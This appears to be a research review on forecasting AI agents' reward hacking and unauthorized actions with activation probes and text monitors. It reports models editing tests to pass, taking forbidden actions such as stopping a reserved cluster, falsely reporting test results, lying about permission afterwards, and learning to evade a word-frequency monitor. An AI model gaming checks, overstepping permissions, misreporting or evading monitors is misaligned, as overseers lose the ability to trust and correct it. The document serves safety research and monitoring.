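In 48 runs where the model cheated, task badness rose from 3.8 to 6.1 percent of the length of the residual stream vector over the ten turns before the first edit. It reached 6.5 percent just after the edit, then fell to 0.8 percent by the end of the run. In 48 runs where the model didn't cheat, task badness rose by only 0.2 percentage points over the matching turns and was still at 5.6 percent at the end.

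The level of task badness is a poor alarm for cheating because 73 percent of the honest runs at some point reached the level at which the other runs cheated. Even if an alarm set at that level caught every cheating run, its Bayes factor would be only 1/0.73, or about 1.4. If 5 percent of runs cheat, an alarm would raise the probability that a run cheats from 5 percent to less than 7 percent.

The rise within a run is more informative. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues compared the three turns before the first edit with turns 10 to 20 before it, and the difference separated cheating from honest runs with an AUROC of 0.77. But this result depends on knowing which turns to compare. For honest runs, they used the turn at which the typical cheating run made its first edit. A live monitor would have to check for a rise at every turn. The median cheating run lasted 45 turns before its first edit, so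 in an honest run of similar length, the monitor could raise a false alarm at any of dozens of turns.

Steering along the direction changes how often Qwen cheats. On a task where Qwen cheated in 97 percent of runs, subtracting the direction, scaled to a quarter of the residual stream's length, reduced this to 39 percent. Adding it on another task raised the rate from 41 to 87 percent. With the direction subtracted, Qwen still identified the tests as impossible but tried honest fixes for longer. In the runs where it did cheat, it made its first edit at a median of turn 62 instead of 45. Each run had a limited number of submissions, so some of the reduction may be cheating that would have happened if the runs had been longer.

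At twice that strength, cheating stopped completely because the model was misreporting its test results. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly said that a test had passed just after reading that it had failed. Even the moderate strength was about ten times the natural rise before an edit, and the researchers agree that natural variation probably explains only part of the cheating.

### Difficulty, failed attempts and mood

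Task difficulty explains much of the success of monitors that forecast failed runs, but it is less of a concern here. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues drew each model's runs from only one or two tasks per comparison, so most comparisons were between attempts at the same task or at two similar ones. They also built separate directions for impossible tasks and for hard tasks on which the work was progressing. Subtracting these directions individually reduced cheating from 97 percent to 80 and 77 percent, respectively, much less than subtracting task badness did. Subtracting an unrelated direction for nostalgia reduced it to 83 percent, so difficulty seems to have had little specific effect.

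It is harder to rule out that the direction tracks the number of failed attempts. The researchers gave the models a sentence saying that a fix had failed for the Nth time and that the test had taken M seconds. Task badness rose with N, up to about ten failures, and did not change with M. This is good evidence that the direction responds to failure and not just to large numbers. The researchers argue that it isn't simply a count because it levels off, but it could be a count that levels off. They matched cheating and honest runs by turn, not by the number of rejected submissions. If the cheating runs had more rejections by that turn, counting rejections might predict cheating just as well, and an operator could do that without access to the model's activations.

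The state may also be partly a reaction to cheating the model is already considering. Directions for guilt, shame and remorse also rose before the first edit, with AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.74. The researchers averaged activations over the model's written reasoning, which might already mention a way around the tests. Measuring the rise only up to the first such mention would show how much warning the direction gives beyond the text.

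The name "task badness" also leaves out an important emotional component. Although the passages contained no emotional language, about a third of the direction (by squared length) lay along directions for emotions, mainly desperation, shame, frustration and feeling overwhelmed. Steering against the emotional part alone, at the same strength, reduced cheating to 33 percent, while steering against the rest reduced it only to 70 percent.

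A comparison with earlier research casts more doubt on the label. Nick Jiang and colleagues had built a "value axis" meant to represent whether a model is on the right track. If both names were accurate, the value axis and task badness should point in nearly opposite directions. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues rebuilt the value axis in Qwen, it was at right angles to task badness. Each direction did about as well as guessing on the other's test. The value axis separated Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues' good and bad passages with an AUROC of 0.46, and task badness scored 0.48 on the value axis's test. The rebuilt value axis scored only 0.71 on its own test, so it may not be very good. Still, at least one of the two directions must represent something narrower than its name suggests.

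Results from the other models were mixed. In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was high in failed runs, whether or not the model cheated. Subtracting it reduced cheating on a different programming task from 18.7 to 4.0 percent, but subtracting one of two random directions reduced cheating to less than 1 percent, apparently by making the model reason for longer. In Gemma-4-31B, task badness rose before cheating on the impossible tests, and steering changed the cheating rate in the expected directions. Steering made no significant difference on business assignments where the model could copy a competitor's work. The researchers suggest that the state drives only deliberate cheating, and that copying may not have counted because the instructions did not clearly forbid it. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

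At least in Qwen, "going badly" is therefore a fair description of what raises activation along this direction, but "about to cheat" is not, because most honest runs on an impossible task reach the same state.

### Measuring selectivity on ordinary text

Researchers can't scan a person's brain through a million everyday situations to count how often the cingulate is active without pain. Neurosynth therefore relies on published experiments, which reflect what neuroscientists chose to study. With a language model, researchers can run as much ordinary text as they like and record how active a feature is at every token.

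Sofroniew and colleagues did this with their emotion vectors, using large collections of documents and chat conversations, and confirmed that the passages with the strongest activity illustrated the right emotions. This check is useful, but it covers only the strongest activity. An alarm might have a lower threshold. To find out how selective the desperation vector is there, researchers would need to sample passages just above that threshold and count how many involve desperation. A large sample also allows very low false alarm rates to be measured. At a rate of 0.09 percent, a million ordinary turns would produce about 900 false alarms, enough to estimate the rate to within a few percent of its value.

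The choice of text still matters, as the choice of studies did in the dispute over pain. A direction such as task badness might rarely be active in ordinary conversations but active in nearly every long run on a task that keeps failing. An operator who plans to monitor such runs would need to measure the false alarm rate on similar runs in which the model never cheated.

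## Forecasting an agent's unauthorized action or reward hack

In the study of cheating by Qwen3.6-27B, most honest runs reached the same "going badly" state as the runs that cheated. Testing a forecast therefore requires situations that differ only in what makes an action wrong. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) built such pairs of tasks for *The Agent Knew*, the best-designed study covered here of forecasting a consequential action by an AI agent. They found a strong signal, but only after the agent had reasoned its way to the action. By then, a monitor that reads the reasoning does as well or slightly better.

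### Two tasks that differ in one fact

In one task, the finance department wants a monthly cloud bill cut from $8,240 to below $5,000. The agent can do this by stopping a single computer cluster that costs $3,400. When the agent looks up the cluster, it learns that another team has reserved it for a customer demonstration and that stopping it is not allowed. The matched task is the same except that the agent is allowed to stop the cluster.

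Fayyazi and colleagues wrote 24 task templates of this kind, covering areas such as data exports, access rights and backups. The two versions of each template differ in one fact, such as a line of policy or a message from the owner. The tools are simulated and mostly don't enforce the rules, so the agent can usually take the forbidden action. Four open models with 20 to 30 billion parameters attempted the tasks. After reading that the action was forbidden, they still took it in 2 percent (Qwen3.8) to 13 percent (Gemma 4) of runs.

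The authorized version matters because a probe could otherwise succeed just by recognizing the action. A probe that had only learned to detect the command for stopping a cluster would easily distinguish it from looking up costs or sending a message. But it would also flag every authorized use of the command, so its AUROC would be 0.5 at separating unauthorized uses from authorized ones. The researchers therefore trained and tested their probe against two kinds of harmless action: other actions in the same templates, and the same critical action when the agent had permission.

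The probe is linear and combines readings from five layers. At each layer, its direction is

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{violation}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}),$$

where the two $\mu$ are average activations and $\Sigma$ describes how the activations vary together. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for other reasons. The researchers calculated the AUROC within each combination of model and template before averaging, so the probe gained nothing from recognizing templates that provoke many violations.

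The researchers also found that a probe could decode the random seed, the number that controls the model's random draws, from the activations. Reading the transcripts would not have revealed this leak. If the seeds had differed systematically between the two versions, a probe could have used them to tell the versions apart. To prevent this, they scrambled the seeds and balanced them across both versions.

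### The time course of the forecast

Before the agent has read the decisive fact, the AUROC is between 0.48 and 0.51, which is about chance. The design guarantees this because the two versions contain the same text up to that point, so the activations can't differ systematically. An agent that stops the cluster without checking first will do so in both versions, and only a fact it hasn't seen makes one of these actions a violation. The chance score is a useful check for leaks, but it doesn't measure how early a model decides what to do.

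The table shows the later scores for the probe and for two monitors that read text. One is a classifier trained on the words the agent has seen and written. The other is Qwen3.8, prompted to read the transcript, including the agent's reasoning, and estimate the risk. Its scores come from a subset of the cases.

| Moment (AUROC) | Probe | Text classifier | Prompted monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after reading the fact | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
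| Two actions before the violation | 0.660 | 0.714 | – |
| One action before | 0.756 | 0.778 | – |
| After the reasoning, before the action | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.944 |
| Same moment, against other actions only | 0.985 | 0.916 | 0.928 |
| Same moment, against the authorized action only | 0.916 | 0.945 | 0.949 |

The first row compares runs that later broke the rule with runs that didn't, all in the unauthorized version. The probe did better than chance and better than both text monitors. The researchers preregistered these three tests, fixing the analysis before the data existed, and all three passed. The effect is small, though. The probe scored only 0.55 when the violation was at least one action away. It scored 0.73 when the violation was the next action, and the prompted monitor scored 0.76.

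The text classifier was ahead two actions before the violation and slightly ahead one action before, though the one-action difference could be chance. These rows leave out many violations, because about a fifth of the agents that broke the rule took no action other than looking things up between reading the fact and breaking the rule, and only half took two or more. The rise from 0.660 to 0.756 may therefore partly reflect which runs each row includes.

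At the last moment before the action, the probe failed both main preregistered comparisons with the text monitors. Its lead of 0.007 over the text classifier could easily be chance, and it trailed the prompted monitor by 0.022 (interval 0.001 to 0.047). In a secondary preregistered comparison, the probe beat the text classifier at separating violations from the agent's other actions. But both text monitors were better at the harder task of separating a violation from the same action with permission, which isn't surprising because the transcript states whether the agent has permission.

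The figures of 0.580 and 0.941 come from different sets of cases. Measured against other actions only, the probe's score rises from 0.756 one action ahead to 0.985 just before the violation. The rise is still large, and it occurs in the turn where the agent writes out its reasoning. In the cloud-bill task, Muse-Glimmer-30B wrote that it might need to stop the cluster "even though stop allowed: no" and that it needed permission, then stopped it without asking. Anyone reading this reasoning would have had the same warning the probe gave.

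The probe caught 84 to 98 percent of violations, depending on the model, with its threshold set to flag about 10 percent of authorized critical actions. If unauthorized actions were rare, most of its alarms would be false. Checking every proposed action, and steering the agent or asking an approver after an alarm, still reduced violations in all four models and left nearly all authorized work intact.

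### Agents that believe they have permission

The probe appears to detect whether the agent considers an action forbidden, rather than whether it is. Fayyazi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in the results that an agent's tools return. The instructions are signed in the user's name, and agents that follow them seem to treat them as genuine. With a threshold that flags 10 percent of harmless actions, the probe flagged only 7 percent of the actions the attacker requested in gpt-oss and 9 percent in Gemma 4. After the researchers retrained it on 29 of the benchmark's tasks, it flagged 88 to 89 percent.

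The probe was equally unhelpful in simulated airline bookings, where gpt-oss broke the airline's policy in about 15 percent of runs. The probe flagged 1.7 percent of the turns in which gpt-oss used a tool, and acting on these alarms didn't reduce the violations. When gpt-oss broke the policy, it generally hadn't learned that the action was forbidden. The probe's unhelpfulness with such violations is similar to a limit of the error positivity, which is larger for mistakes that people notice.

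Even for violations that the agent recognizes, some of what the probe learned is specific to the kind of rule. The researchers retrained it eight times, each time leaving out one family of tasks and testing it on that family. Its average AUROC for distinguishing violations from the same actions taken with permission fell from 0.90 to 0.81, which exceeded the preregistered limit of a 0.05 drop. For tasks about budgets and service limits, it fell from 0.97 to 0.64. A spending limit is a different kind of constraint from an owner's refusal, so the probe may have learned too narrow a representation of "forbidden".

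### What counts as a reward hack

An agent can also cheat on a task without breaking an explicit rule. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, define such reward hacking with two scores. The proxy reward $R$ is the share of an incomplete set of tests that a program passes, and training rewards the model for it. The gold reward $R^*$ is the share of a complete set that it passes. A solution is a hack if

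$$R \geq \tau_R \quad\text{and}\quad R^* \leq \tau_G,$$

where $\tau_R$ is a high threshold and $\tau_G$ a low one. In one set of examples, hacks had a proxy reward of at least 0.8 and a gold reward below 0.1. For instance, a program that should sort a list can instead return an object that claims to be equal to anything. A test that compares it with the sorted list will pass.

Beigi and colleagues forecast reward hacking across stages of training rather than within a single run. At successive stages, they showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it and what loophole it used. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the answers showed a growing understanding of the tests before hacking became common. Stages with little hacking but high scores on these questions were followed by stages with frequent hacking. A developer could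 use the scores as a warning to repair the tests before training continues. The scores can't identify which answer will be a hack. Because hacking came late in training, they also have to predict it better than a forecast based only on how long training has run.

### A probe for a model trained to hack

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, looked for a signal of reward hacking while the model writes. They fine-tuned two versions each of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Falcon3-7B, one on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking. They then trained classifiers on sparse autoencoder latents to tell which version had produced each token, and treated the classifiers' output as the probability of hacking.

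These labels make the timing hard to interpret. Every token from the hack-trained version counts as hacking, including those written before it has done anything wrong. In Llama the score was highest early in the reasoning and then declined, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. In Falcon the pattern depended on how many hacking examples the model had trained on. Wilhelm and colleagues describe the signal as often emerging early, but an early high score may only mean that the text came from the hack-trained version. They also averaged the scores in groups of 64 tokens from the start of the reasoning, without marking where a hack began, so the results can't show whether the signal comes before or after the choice to hack.

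The classifiers carried over to unseen models trained on mixtures of 5 to 90 percent hacking examples. Wilhelm and colleagues compared the classifiers' verdicts on whole answers with GPT-4o's and found F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.95. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hacks caught. These scores are hard to judge without knowing how common hacks were, because if 80 percent of a model's answers were hacks, flagging every answer would score 0.89.

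### Before and after the first token of a hack

A much smaller experiment tested a probe both before and after the model began its answer. In *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to evaluate expressions such as 25 − 12 − 18. The grader had a planted bug that made it also accept the result of adding all the numbers together. The model never found this loophole on its own, so the prompt showed the wrong number as the answer from a previous attempt and included an example of copying it. Within about five training steps, the model was copying the number every time.

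A probe at the last token of the prompt predicted hacks with an AUROC of 0.565, close to chance. A probe on the first few tokens of the answer scored 0.996, but a hacked answer was only a few tokens long, so those tokens already contained the hack. Comparing the answer with the number in the prompt caught every hack.

The post concludes that the model decides to copy while it is writing. That may be right, but the probe's score would also be low if the model was about equally likely to copy on every prompt. The hint in the prompt did lead to the hack, which never appeared without it. When the grader also required a few lines of working, the model solved the problems honestly rather than learning to fake the working.

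### Shortcuts in competition programming

*HackTrace* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides much more data, from 173,561 runs in which Qwen3-8B tried to solve programming problems. The model had up to three turns per run, each of at most 600 tokens, and saw the test results after each failed turn. In one setting it could rewrite the tests as well as its solution, and in the other the tests were read-only. GPT-5.4 judged whether the final files contained a shortcut, such as a weakened test or an answer copied from the examples.

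The labels count a shortcut even if it doesn't work. For example, an agent that deletes one failing test and then fails another has still tried to cheat. This mattered because, when the tests were editable, detectors trained only on successful hacks had AUROCs between 0.13 and 0.65 for attempted shortcuts. Most of them tended to rate attempts as less suspicious than honest work.

The main detector for unfinished turns gives every token a score $u_i$ based on the activations at two layers, and averages the eight highest so far:

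$$S(t) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i \in \text{top 8 of first } t} u_i.$$

A short suspicious passage can therefore raise the score even in a long, mostly ordinary program. The score also can't fall as the turn goes on, because a new token enters the average only by replacing a lower one. An average of $S(t)$ over many runs would therefore climb towards the end of the turn even if the token scores had no upward trend. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by comparing shortcut and honest runs on the same problem at the same fraction of the way through the final turn.

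| Share of the final turn written (AUROC) | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editable tests | 0.887 | 0.896 | 0.940 | 0.950 | 0.975 | 0.981 |
| Read-only tests | 0.623 | 0.716 | 0.873 | 0.946 | 0.995 | 0.997 |

With read-only tests, most of the signal appears while the model is writing the code, which suggests that the detector picks up the shortcut as it takes shape. The high early score with editable tests looks more like a forecast, but the detector may be responding to a test rewritten in an earlier turn, which is still in the model's input, or to opening words that show which file the model is about to change. Jiang and colleagues say their results do not establish detection before the act, because they measured how far the model was through its turn, not how far it was from starting the shortcut.

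The prompts invited cheating by including an instruction to make the tests pass "by any means necessary". When the tests were read-only, the prompt also included a statement that printing the expected outputs directly would count as success. It is debatable whether a model that follows such a prompt is reward hacking. With read-only tests, removing the invitation reduced the share of runs with a shortcut from 22 to 0.9 percent. With editable tests, the share was 16.3 percent with the invitation and 19.5 percent without it, so the opportunity to edit the tests seems to have been enough to lead to shortcuts.

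Honest and cheating runs had the same prompt, so the invitation doesn't explain the detector's scores. The detector also worked on the neutral prompts without retraining. With read-only tests, it caught 27 of the 37 shortcuts and flagged 0.1 percent of honest runs. With editable tests, it caught 82 percent of shortcuts but flagged 3 percent of honest runs, three times the intended false alarm rate.

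Once the turn was finished, the activations added little. A simple classifier using 22 features of the final files, such as whether a test had been removed, had an AUROC of 0.985, compared with 0.987 for the activation detector. Combining these features with several activation detectors raised the AUROC to 0.997. For unfinished turns, the researchers compared their detector with another activation probe. A comparison with a text classifier that reads the same unfinished code would be more informative.

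### When the written plan gives the action away

METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) also suggests that text is often enough to detect reward hacking. Its best prompted monitor did so with an AUROC of 0.96. Showing monitors the model's reasoning made little difference, probably because the hack is visible in the code. Reasoning helped much more in detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, which often leaves no trace in the output.

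An activation probe would be more valuable if agents hid their plans. Fayyazi and colleagues told some agents that a monitor would flag any reasoning about permissions and that they should keep to the technical steps. These agents evidently didn't hide enough to evade the prompted monitor, which flagged 96 percent of violations just before the action, compared with 85 percent for the probe.

The probe did have an advantage in forecasting whether the agent would later lie about the violation. Some agents took the forbidden action, asked for permission as though they hadn't, and then reported that they couldn't act because permission was denied. Across all lie forecasts, the probe's lead of 0.06 over the prompted monitor failed its preregistered test. When the agents had been told to keep permissions out of their reasoning, the lead was 0.16, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.28, and passed its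 own preregistered test. But the classifier trained on text scored 0.78 in that condition, close to the probe's 0.81, so the probe had a clear advantage only over the prompted monitor, a general-purpose model with no training on this task.

Training against a monitor can also teach a model to evade it. When Jiang and colleagues penalized shortcuts using a classifier based on word frequencies, the classifier's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.14 as the model learned to write shortcuts the classifier missed. An activation detector not used in the training still flagged 96 percent of these shortcuts. However, the classifier based on features of the files also remained effective when the researchers used it as the penalty, so a text monitor doesn't have to be this easy to evade. Fayyazi and colleagues didn't test agents trained to evade their probe.

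The most dependable benefit of a probe is speed. In the study, the prompted monitor took about 33 seconds to check an action, while scoring the activations took less than a tenth of a second. An operator could therefore use a probe to check every action and send only the flagged ones to a slower monitor or a person. This would save time and money, but it would not give an earlier warning than the text does.

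A probe has more to add before the agent has written a plan, but the signal is weak then. Just after the agent read the decisive fact, the probe's AUROC was 0.58. If the scores for harmless runs and for runs that end in a violation follow bell curves of equal width, an alarm that flags 10 percent of the harmless runs would catch only about 16 percent of the violations.
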